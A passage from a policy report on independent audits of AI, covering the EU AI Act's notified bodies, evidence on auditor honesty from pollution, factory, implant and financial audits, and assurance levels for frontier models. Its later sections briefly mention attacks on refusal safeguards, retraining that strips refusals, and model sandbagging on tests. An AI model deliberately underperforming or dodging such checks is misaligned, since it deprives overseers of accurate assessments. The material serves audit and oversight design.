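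If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the company corrects the fault by a set deadline. According to Springlex's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies*, the body must report these decisions, and any refusals to certify, to the national authority that supervises it. The act also requires an appeal procedure against a notified body's decisions but does not specify who may appeal. The company clearly can, but it is less certain that a supporter whom the system wrongly stopped at the gate could challenge the certificate.

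### Who the reviewers are and who pays them

Most notified bodies are commercial certifiers, such as BSI, which already reviews medical devices. To work under the AI Act, a certifier applies to a "notifying authority" in its country. This authority, or the national accreditation body on its behalf, checks whether the certifier meets the requirements in Article 31. Different officials must make the decision. The authority then informs the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the certifier is accredited and two months if it relied on other evidence.

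Under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure*, the authority must state which procedures and types of AI system the certifier's designation covers. The amendment added a list of codes for this purpose. To review the stadium system, a certifier would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for AI that processes images and video.

DATUREX's *Recital 126*, a copy of part of the act's preamble, lists the main conditions for notified bodies as independence, competence, cybersecurity and the absence of conflicts of interest. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and reviewers may not help design, market or use high-risk AI systems, though the body may use those it needs for its own operations. Staff in these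 roles also may not do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement, so a firm that had written the stadium company's quality manual could not then approve it.

The body must also have enough permanent staff who understand the relevant technology, data and law. Under Article 33, it may subcontract some work, such as testing cameras at night, but only if the provider agrees and the subcontractor meets the same conditions. The body remains fully responsible for the result and needs enough expertise to judge the subcontractor's work. Under Article 34, it must avoid unnecessary burdens on small companies without lowering the standard of the review.

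Providers normally choose and pay their own reviewers, and none of these conditions prevents that. A reviewer with no shares in the stadium company and no consultancy contract with it may still hope to be hired to assess its next product. The act requires lower fees for smaller companies, but this does not make the reviewer more independent of its client.

The amendment creates an exception for providers supervised by the Commission's AI Office, such as those that build a system on their own general-purpose model. If their system needs an outside review, they apply to the Commission, which assigns the review to a notified body. The provider still pays the body directly, but the body acts for the Commission, which can immediately take the work away if the body does it badly. This gives the body a reason to satisfy the Commission and not only the provider. The exception won't affect many products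 because the AI Office does not supervise AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A notified body can also lose its designation. If the notifying authority has good reason to think that a body no longer meets the conditions, it must investigate and give the body a chance to respond. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The Commission can step in if a member state does not act.

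When a notified body loses its designation, the companies it certified do not necessarily have to stop selling their systems at once. The authority must ensure that any certificates the body should not have issued are suspended or withdrawn. Its other certificates can remain valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. This is fair to companies that did nothing wrong, but it only works if another body has time to take on their systems.

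### Are there enough reviewers?

*Article 35* of the act requires the European Commission to give each notified body a number and keep a public list of them. The list's growth depends first on governments, because a certifier cannot apply until its member state has designated a notifying authority. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the national authorities, found most member states behind schedule a week before their deadline of 2 August 2025. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, twelve had made some progress, and six had designated neither, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that follows the act.

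Certifiers must also be willing to review AI systems. RAPS's *Euro Convergence*, a report from a conference on medical regulation, quotes Koen Cobbaert of the manufacturer Philips, who said that only 20 of the 44 members of Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, were interested in a designation under the AI Act. He expected more consolidation among them. A speaker from BSI said the process was difficult because there was little guidance on how the act would work and competent staff were hard to recruit. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has since published some guidance, the *Conformity assessment guideline* (2025), but had to plan an update for the amendment before anyone had used the guideline in a compulsory review.

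Uncertain demand may also make certifiers hesitate. A firm that hires specialists in face recognition could lose much of the expected work once the missing standards appear. Medical devices are a steadier source of work because most will need a notified body whatever happens to the standards.

Medical devices are also where a shortage of reviewers would hurt most. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports a warning from Team-NB that a lack of reviewers could "massively hinder" the act. A manufacturer whose notified body has no AI designation might have to find a second reviewer or switch to a new one. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) addresses the problem. QbD Group's *New revision of Team-NB Position Paper on European AI Act* explains that the association raised the possibility of extending its members' existing designations for medical software to cover AI. This would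 save time and money for its own members as well as for manufacturers.

The legislators accepted much of this. A certifier can now make a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, if that product law allows it. A certifier that already works under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act. Certifiers already designated for these products may also assess AI before they have an AI designation, if an authority has already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for one by 28 January 2028.

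Notified bodies' temporary power to review AI may expire before the rules for AI in products start in August 2028. The amendment's preamble describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it in January 2028. If the preamble is right, a body that applied for approval on the last permitted day would be unable to review AI until an authority had approved it, just as manufacturers were rushing to finish. The article itself sets only the deadline for applying and does not say that the power then ends. Given this uncertainty, a notified body would be wise to apply early.

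Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* attributes the postponement of the rules partly to the unfinished system for outside assessment. The delay has given everyone more time, but AI systems will have to compete with other digital products for reviewers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, tells member states to strive to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, according to Springlex's *Article 35 Notification*. Some of the people who can test a connected camera for security faults could also test its face-recognition software.

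### Criticism from accreditation experts

The most detailed criticism of the procedures comes from four staff members of DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, writing in their own names. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) identify which procedures each product law allows for each type of product, from lifts to pleasure boats. They argue that the act borrows too much from laws whose drafters mostly did not consider AI.

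Part of the problem is that AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment. A product that was fairly harmless without AI may need no such assessment, so it stays outside the high-risk rules even if the AI makes it more dangerous. The AI Act's preamble acknowledges that AI can bring risks that product laws do not address, but the Act's test for high-risk products does not take those risks into account.

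Custom-made medical devices are their worst example. A hospital might commission software made for a particular patient to help doctors make a life-or-death decision. Medical-device law puts such software in its highest risk class, but generally exempts custom-made devices from outside review unless they are implants. Because of that exemption, the AI Act does not treat the software as high-risk, so its developer does not even have the duties that would apply under internal control. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably did not intend this gap, and the amendment did not close it.

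Jacobs and colleagues also question whether procedures borrowed from product law suit AI. Some product laws let a reviewer examine a sample of the product without looking at the manufacturer's quality management system. This can work for a gas heater whose design stays the same. It is much less adequate for a system that keeps learning, or whose behaviour its developers cannot fully predict, because a single inspection does not show how the company will respond when the system changes. For such systems, they consider it essential to examine the organisation as well as the product, and to keep checking after the sale.

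The original act required the reviewer to examine the AI documentation of such products, but not always the quality system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding the quality system and dropping the requirement to examine the documentation. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would only reverse the problem, since a reviewer could then approve a company's procedures without testing its AI. The final amendment requires both, along with periodic audits, which almost completely addresses their objection.

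It does not answer their criticism of internal control, which involves no continuing surveillance by anyone outside the company. Because they work in accreditation, they may favour more outside assessment. They do conclude that the standards for accrediting reviewers mostly suit AI, although experts chose many of those standards before products contained it. They also warn companies that a CE mark does not protect them from lawsuits over defective products.

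### Should more uses need an outside review?

The Commission can extend the notified bodies' role without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it require all or part of the Annex VII procedure for the other uses in Annex III, including hiring, credit and education. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies can take on more work. Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change within three months.

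Hiring software is a good candidate for review by a notified body, because the seller judges whether the software is biased and rejected applicants cannot check the result. A notified body could ask for the shortlisting ratio at several cut-offs, examine the data and refuse a certificate if the seller had no convincing reason to accept a ratio of 0.74. An honest seller can currently hire an auditor, but it cannot get an official certificate to distinguish itself from careless sellers, because Article 43 allows only internal control for hiring software.

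The difference in treatment is also hard to justify by the size of the risk. A face-recognition system can get an innocent person stopped by the police, but a biased credit or hiring system can affect thousands of people for years without anyone noticing.

The shortage of reviewers is, for now, a strong objection to requiring outside reviews. As an illustration, if a review takes one reviewer 40 working days, a notified body with ten qualified reviewers who each work 200 days a year can complete 50 reviews a year if it does nothing else. If 1,000 hiring, credit and education systems needed certificates in the same year, they would fully occupy 20 such bodies, not counting surveillance audits. Even if a review took half as long, ten bodies would have no time for medical devices. Delay could keep good products off the market and would favour large companies that can afford to wait.

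Cost is a weaker objection. At €1,500 a day, the same review would cost €60,000, which is a lot for a company with a dozen employees and one product, but little for a large seller whose software ranks millions of applicants. The Commission could also limit the cost by requiring only part of Annex VII. For hiring software, having a reviewer examine the documentation, with the power to demand further tests, would probably be more valuable than a full review of the company's procedures, especially as a standard for those procedures already exists.

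More reviews would not help if the reviewers did poor work. Notified bodies have approved bad companies before, including the French maker of fraudulent breast implants. A carelessly issued certificate for hiring software could do harm, because employers would trust the product more and might stop questioning it.

It therefore makes sense to wait, but not indefinitely. The Commission's power runs until 1 August 2029 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the governments object. Since the rules for hiring software start in December 2027, the Commission will have about 20 months of experience with them by the first renewal. It could measure the capacity of notified bodies with surveys, as the EU already does for medical devices. Gesundheit Österreich GmbH (2026), the Austrian public health institute, ran the twentieth such survey in March. Judging internal control will be harder,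 because the Commission can find out how many self-assessed systems fail to meet the requirements only if authorities inspect some that nobody has complained about.

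## Do outside auditors report more truthfully?

The case for sending more AI systems to outside reviewers assumes that a reviewer who finds a fault will report it. The traditional reason to expect this is that an auditor works for many clients, so its reputation should be worth more to it than the fee from any one of them. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) applies this theory to firms that check AI and reviews the ways it can fail. Customers may never learn that an audit was bad. One client may pay so much that the auditor can't afford to lose it. An auditor may even profit from being known as accommodating, because some clients want that.

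AI auditing is too new to settle whether outside auditors report more truthfully, but other industries have relied on them for decades, and researchers ran an experiment in one of those industries.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat introduced compulsory outside audits for its more polluting plants in 1996. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and scientists, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for filing false reports. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure.

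Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800), but plants reported paying an average of 24,000, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator barely used the reports, and industry went to court, unsuccessfully, to have the audits abolished because nobody was following them up.

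Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, all of which had to have audits, and randomly chose about half for the new system in 2009 and 2010. The other half kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
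2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places in the same way. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
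4. In the second year, the auditor's fee also depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning of possible back-checks. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

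Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where a plant passes without attracting attention. The share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit was 73% for the auditors and 19% for the back-checks.

The pattern held for other pollutants. Across all of them, auditors reported about 85% of readings at old-system plants as within the limits, compared with 56% in the back-checks, a gap of 29 percentage points. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points, so false reports of compliance fell by roughly 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

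Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firms reported compliance less often at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement can't be due simply to better auditors joining the new system. Most rules for auditors, including Gujarat's old ones, try to select competent and honest people, but what these firms reported depended on who had hired them and whether anyone would check.

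Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary) lower than that of plants under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the old-system group influence it, and capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

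The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. A truthful report gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to punish the violations it showed, and the regulator was much harsher with the worst violators. When it acted against plants that exceeded a limit by less than 50%, it threatened closure or cut off their power in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

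### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all four and there were too few plants to test each one alone. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could go on inventing readings. If colleges checked readings but plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. And an auditor assigned at random would still skimp on measurement if the fee didn't cover its cost.

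When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, although nobody randomised its timing and something else may have changed at the start of that year. There is also tentative evidence that the back-checks had a separate effect. Auditors at old-system plants reported more accurately when a college had recently back-checked one of their clients, probably because they realised it could happen again.

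However, auditors under the new system were already reporting more pollution from the start of the first year, when nobody had announced any penalty for inaccuracy. Independent selection and payment may explain this, but the auditors may also have feared that the regulator would exclude them if the back-checks went badly.

The new system did not significantly change the share of plants that submitted no audit report, which was between 26% and 36% in each group each year. Some of these plants had closed. Others disputed that the rules applied to them, much like the New York employers who decide that the city's hiring law doesn't cover their software. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that some especially dirty plants were avoiding audits.

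The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Audits of clothing and toy factories

Companies that buy clothes, toys and electronics from factories abroad often hire auditors to look for child labour, illegal working hours and blocked fire exits. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits.

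In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied what influences the number of violations that auditors record. They used data from one of the world's largest auditing companies on 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory under different conditions, so permanent differences between factories could not distort the results.

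Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They recorded 0.6 fewer (about 8%) when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer paid. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded about 4% fewer violations than other teams. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors look for the problems they already know about and may grow friendly with the managers.

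Training had the opposite effect. Teams recorded 0.14 more violations per audit for each extra course their best-trained member had taken in auditing skills, such as detecting a manipulated payroll, or about one more violation for every seven courses. Postgraduate degrees made no significant difference. More experienced teams recorded more violations, but each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Mixed teams of men and women recorded about half a violation more than all-male teams.

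These results are less conclusive than those from Gujarat because nobody recounted the violations to check whether the longer lists were more accurate. A returning auditor may also record fewer violations because the factory has fixed the problems found last time, although Short and colleagues allowed for the number of earlier audits. Nobody randomised who paid, either. The buyer nearly always decided that, and the auditing company told the researchers that it assigned staff mainly by language and availability, which makes bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

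An 8% difference is small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. This may be because buyers usually decided which factories to audit, so even a factory that paid for its audit had limited ability to seek out a lenient auditor. Plants in Gujarat both chose and paid their auditors. If this explanation is right, choosing the auditor distorts reports more than paying for the audit does, but the two settings differ in too many other ways to be sure.

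Counting the violations in a database can also leave out some of the pressure on auditors. Some auditors told Human Rights Watch that clients had asked them to delete findings, or to share the more serious ones orally or in separate emails instead of in the report.

### What the certifier of PIP's breast implants missed

An auditor can also mislead the public unintentionally, by certifying a product it has not examined closely enough. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and some 300,000 women received them, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). PIP had appointed the German notified body TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

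TÜV Rheinland first approved that system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 it also certified the implants' design, which specified an approved gel made by Nusil. But PIP had been using an unapproved gel since October 2002, and continued until French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010.

Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP and announced all of them in advance. According to the facts before the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV Rheinland never ordered an inspection of the implants themselves. The announcements helped PIP conceal its unapproved gel, because staff hid it only when they knew that auditors were coming. The company also deleted its purchases of that gel from its computer records.

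However, PIP did not falsify its records of buying the approved gel. They showed that it bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants, according to France's highest civil court (Cour de cassation, *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*, 2023). Anyone who compared the two figures would have seen that the implants must contain something else, and a call to Nusil would have confirmed it.

German and French courts worked from different accounts of what the auditors had inspected. In the German account, TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records. The French courts found that auditors had checked the purchasing department on visits from November 2004 onwards. If the French account is right, the auditors checked the relevant department but failed to compare purchases with production.

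TÜV Rheinland replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds because PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel and allow for existing stocks. It also cited an official report in which PIP's implants ruptured no more often than other manufacturers' until late 2009. These would be good answers if purchases had been a little low, but they are less convincing for a year with none.

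Elisabeth Schmitt, whose case reached the EU court, received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland and lost in two German courts before a third asked the EU court what the law required. In 2017 the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine products or read the manufacturer's business records. But it had to act with due diligence, and if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to establish whether the device could keep its certificate. The court also held that the notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when patients could claim damages.

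An auditor who rarely looks at products or records will rarely find the evidence that, under this standard, obliges it to look harder. The French courts reduced this problem by treating the missing purchases as such evidence. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) accepted the claims of 13,456 women and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each. In 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties, but it overturned the compensation and sent that question to another court because the appeal judges had blamed the auditors for certification from April 2001, before the fraud began.

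The same appeal court had found TÜV Rheinland free of fault in 2015. Judges with years to study a case can disagree about what a careful auditor should have done, so the threat of liability gives other auditors a rather vague incentive.

PIP chose its own certifier, but the case is weak evidence that this caused the failure, since the courts faulted the auditors for what they did not check. There were some signs of closeness between PIP and its certifier. Prescrire's *Dispositifs médicaux* (2023), an article in a French medical journal, reports that the Cour de cassation noted confusion at TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary between auditing PIP and managing the financial side of its certification.

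Prescrire also describes how hard it is for outsiders to check a notified body's work. The journal asked another certifier, GMED, for the clinical data it had used when it decided to lift the suspension of an intrauterine device's certificate. GMED refused because of its contract with the manufacturer and its duty of confidentiality. The EU strengthened notified bodies' powers over medical devices in 2017, but under the AI Act, a notified body will still decide for itself whether to retest a system it has certified.

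### Who inspects the auditors after Enron?

Financial auditing shows what can happen when a government lets companies choose and pay their auditors but has someone else inspect the auditors' work. The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen earned about as much from consulting and other services for Enron as from the audit, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost it both kinds of income.

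Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit organisation that decides which auditors may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

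The effect of the inspections is hard to measure because the PCAOB must inspect every auditor of companies listed in the United States, which leaves no uninspected American auditors for comparison. The rule also covers the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, but some foreign governments did not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016) used this difference in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* to compare foreign auditors who were open to inspection with others who were not.

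Lamoreaux found that auditors open to American inspection did better audits, judged by signs such as whether they warned that a company might not survive or reported weaknesses in its internal controls. This was true both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one. The study can't prove that inspections were the cause, since countries that refused entry to American inspectors may also have differed in other ways that affect audits. But it suggests that a second overseer can improve audits even where one already exists.

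Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found a similar effect among companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. Audits of these companies improved after the PCAOB first inspected the auditor, and by more than the threat of inspection alone could explain. Auditors seem to have changed their general practice, not just their work on the files that inspectors were likely to open.

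*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) examined the part of an audit that covers a company's safeguards against error and fraud, and its results are also consistent with inspections improving that work. But it gives two reasons why inspections might achieve less than they should. Inspectors do not choose audits at random, so the faults they find may not be typical. And an auditor that corrects its faults will probably charge more and deliver more bad news, either of which may lead the client to dismiss it. Random back-checks and assigned auditors addressed both problems in Gujarat.

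### How far do these lessons apply to AI?

The auditors in Gujarat's old system were independent third parties by the usual definition. They were licensed and qualified, and could serve a client only for a limited time, but they still reported false results on a large scale. So when an AI company says an independent auditor has checked its system, readers learn little about the result unless the company also says who chose the auditor, who paid and whether anyone could check the work.

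The evidence is strongest for changing how auditors are chosen, paid and inspected all at once. The financial studies suggest that inspecting auditors helps even if clients still choose and pay them, though they don't show how much false reporting remains. In the factory study, auditors paid by the audited company wrote modestly more lenient reports. These studies don't establish that a neutral body must appoint every AI auditor, or that such appointments would be enough.

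The analogy is weakest where auditors have no agreed way to measure what they are auditing. A back-check can expose a false report only if two competent people would normally get the same answer. Tests of water samples meet this condition, and so do some tests of AI. If an auditor reports that hiring software shortlists women at 0.81 times the rate of men, and a second auditor runs the same version on the same applications with the same cut-off and gets 0.67, the first auditor needs to explain the difference.

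There is no agreed test for the dangers of a general-purpose model, so two honest auditors might choose different tests and reach different conclusions. Paying auditors according to whether their results match could even do harm, because they would earn the most by running the tests everyone else runs and would lose money by finding a danger the others had missed.

When results can't be compared, an inspector can still check how an auditor worked, as the PCAOB does. The inspector can ask whether the auditor ran the tests it described, kept the results and followed up on anything odd, such as a year without gel purchases. Even this is easier in finance, where auditors apply established accounting rules. Langenbucher points out that the law on AI is still changing and that reviewers must translate between legal and technical experts, which financial auditors seldom need to do.

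Frequent updates would also complicate back-checks of AI. Half of the back-checks under Gujarat's new system took place within ten days of the audit. A software company might release an update in that time, so a second auditor would need access to the version that the first one tested.

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors and clients. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and more than 30 audit firms. The market for hiring software might support something similar, but there are only a few frontier developers and few organisations able to test their models. If three auditors all hope for future work from the same five companies, assigning them at random would do little to reduce their incentive to please those companies.

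A complex AI system also takes time to understand. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year when auditors need a lot of time and effort to get to know a client. This carries a risk, because returning auditors in the factory study recorded fewer violations. Short and colleagues recommend rotating the individual auditors. An audit firm could then keep its records and much of its knowledge of an AI developer while sending people who have not already decided where the problems are.

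## What must an auditor of AI be able to see and test?

An honest auditor can still approve a bad product if it sees too little of the product, as PIP's certifier did without ever ordering an inspection of the implants. An auditor of AI could make the same mistake by reading about a model without testing it.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim it is checking. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. An auditor could read the developer's documents, query the model, examine its internals and training records, interview staff, or monitor the logs for months.

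### Checking one claim at five depths

Suppose a developer reports in its safety documents that its model refused 99% of 2,000 dangerous requests. An auditor who only reads documents can still ask who wrote the requests and what counted as a refusal. If all 2,000 were blunt one-line questions in English, we learn little about how the model would respond to someone who spends an afternoon rewording a question. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, lists faults that this kind of review can find, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But documents describe safeguards as the company designed them, so the auditor can't tell from them whether anyone switched a safety filter on, or whether a scoring script counted garbled answers as refusals.

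An auditor has to query the model. It can repeat the developer's own tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this often reveals errors in the original testing or shows that the results are sensitive to small changes in wording. The auditor can then attack the safeguards as a criminal might, for example by spreading a request over many messages or using an unusual notation for a chemical.

A single dangerous answer disproves the claim that the model always refuses dangerous requests, but an auditor can't prove the claim by counting refusals. If the auditor sends 3,000 requests, chosen at random from the dangerous ones that users send, and the model refuses them all, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the model fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such requests. If users send a million of them a year, the model could still give nearly 1,000 dangerous answers. The auditor can conclude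 even less about attackers, who don't choose their wording at random and keep trying until something works.

Ideally, the auditor also queries a version of the model without safeguards to see whether it can give useful help with a weapon. If it can, the public's safety depends on the model's refusals. Otherwise, a failed refusal does little harm.

With access to the model's internals, the auditor can retrain a copy on a few examples to see how easily the refusals disappear. It can also look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Training records may show that the developer trained the model on the test questions, in which case its refusals are weak evidence of how it would respond to other questions. The auditor can also compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model it tested is the one on sale. But there is no established way to prove from a model's internals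 that it will refuse every dangerous request, so this evidence can only supplement the queries.

Interviews can explain what the records leave out. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In his view, an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none, and auditors mainly need access to people. An engineer can explain in five minutes which of three filters is running. A member of the safety team might mention that a manager relaxed a threshold the week before the release. But staff can forget things or protect their employer, so the auditor should check their answers against the records.

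Logs show what happens after the tests. A model might pass its audit in March, but if the developer loosens a filter in May because it was blocking chemistry homework, the model could start answering questions it used to refuse. An auditor with continuing access to the logs could notice the change. But some conversations may not be logged, and the developer may be able to edit the logs.

An auditor who did all five things could assess the model correctly and still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe several ways it can happen. The developer may have other models with weaker safeguards, perhaps for internal use or for one large customer. A model that refuses a request in a chat may still help with it as part of an agent, a program that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. And if the developer's security is poor, a thief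 can copy the model and run it without the filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how deep it went. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The table applies them to the claim about refusals and includes the paper's loose cost estimates.

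| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and some internal information | Standard tests revealed no glaring failure to refuse | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, samples of training logs, internal safety documents, interviews across the company | The developer tested refusals as it described, and sells the model it tested | $1 million or more |
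| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | There is no major hidden model or gap in the safeguards, barring very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several separate audit teams, surprise inspections | The claim holds even if the developer is trying hard to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

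The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor must trust the developer. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the developer says. At AAL-2, the auditor can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a secret training run. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and the paper suggests governments might one day need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by the middle of the year. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible but might become so during 2027 if large investments began soon. Several authors work for organisations that assess AI, which would gain business from these recommendations.

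Audits don't always fit one level. When METR investigated OpenAI's agents, its researchers read internal transcripts that an AAL-1 auditor would not normally see, but they could not assess the company's safeguards. A list of what the auditor saw, and what it asked for but did not get, is therefore more informative than the audit's level. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state what was excluded and why. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

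The paper also proposes safeguards for the auditor's independence, which become stricter at higher levels. At every level, the fee must not depend on the result, and the lead auditor should own no shares in the developer. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and requires the auditor to have several sources of income. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. For all levels, the paper calls for urgent research into alternatives to payment by the audited company, and for a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors.

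Some of these safeguards will be hard to apply in such a small market. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%, and there may not be seven willing to pay. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would let these experts do narrow technical work if they disclose their holdings and work under a lead auditor who has none.

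### Grading independence

Auditors increasingly use AI models, for instance to read thousands of transcripts, and this can compromise an audit even if the human auditors are independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales and using the lowest score as the overall grade.

One scale rates who does the audit, from the team that runs the system (0) to an auditor that an outside party appoints and pays (3). Another rates the technology behind the auditing tool. A tool that uses the same model as the audited system scores 0 because it is likely to have the same blind spots. A tool with a different model family, vendor and software scores 2. To score 3, a tool must share no learned component with the audited system, which might mean combining models from several vendors with fixed rules that anyone can rerun. If either side won't disclose what its system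 uses, the score can't exceed 1.

The evidence score depends on who could have falsified the records. If the only evidence of a refusal is the model's own account, the score is 0. Ordinary company logs score 1, because the company can rewrite them. Signed records with an outside witness score 2, because later changes would show. Records from protected hardware score 3, because the hardware stops the company from inventing them.

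The argument for using different technology rests on a formula. Suppose the developer's monitor misses a share *p* of dangerous answers, the auditor's tool misses the same share, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

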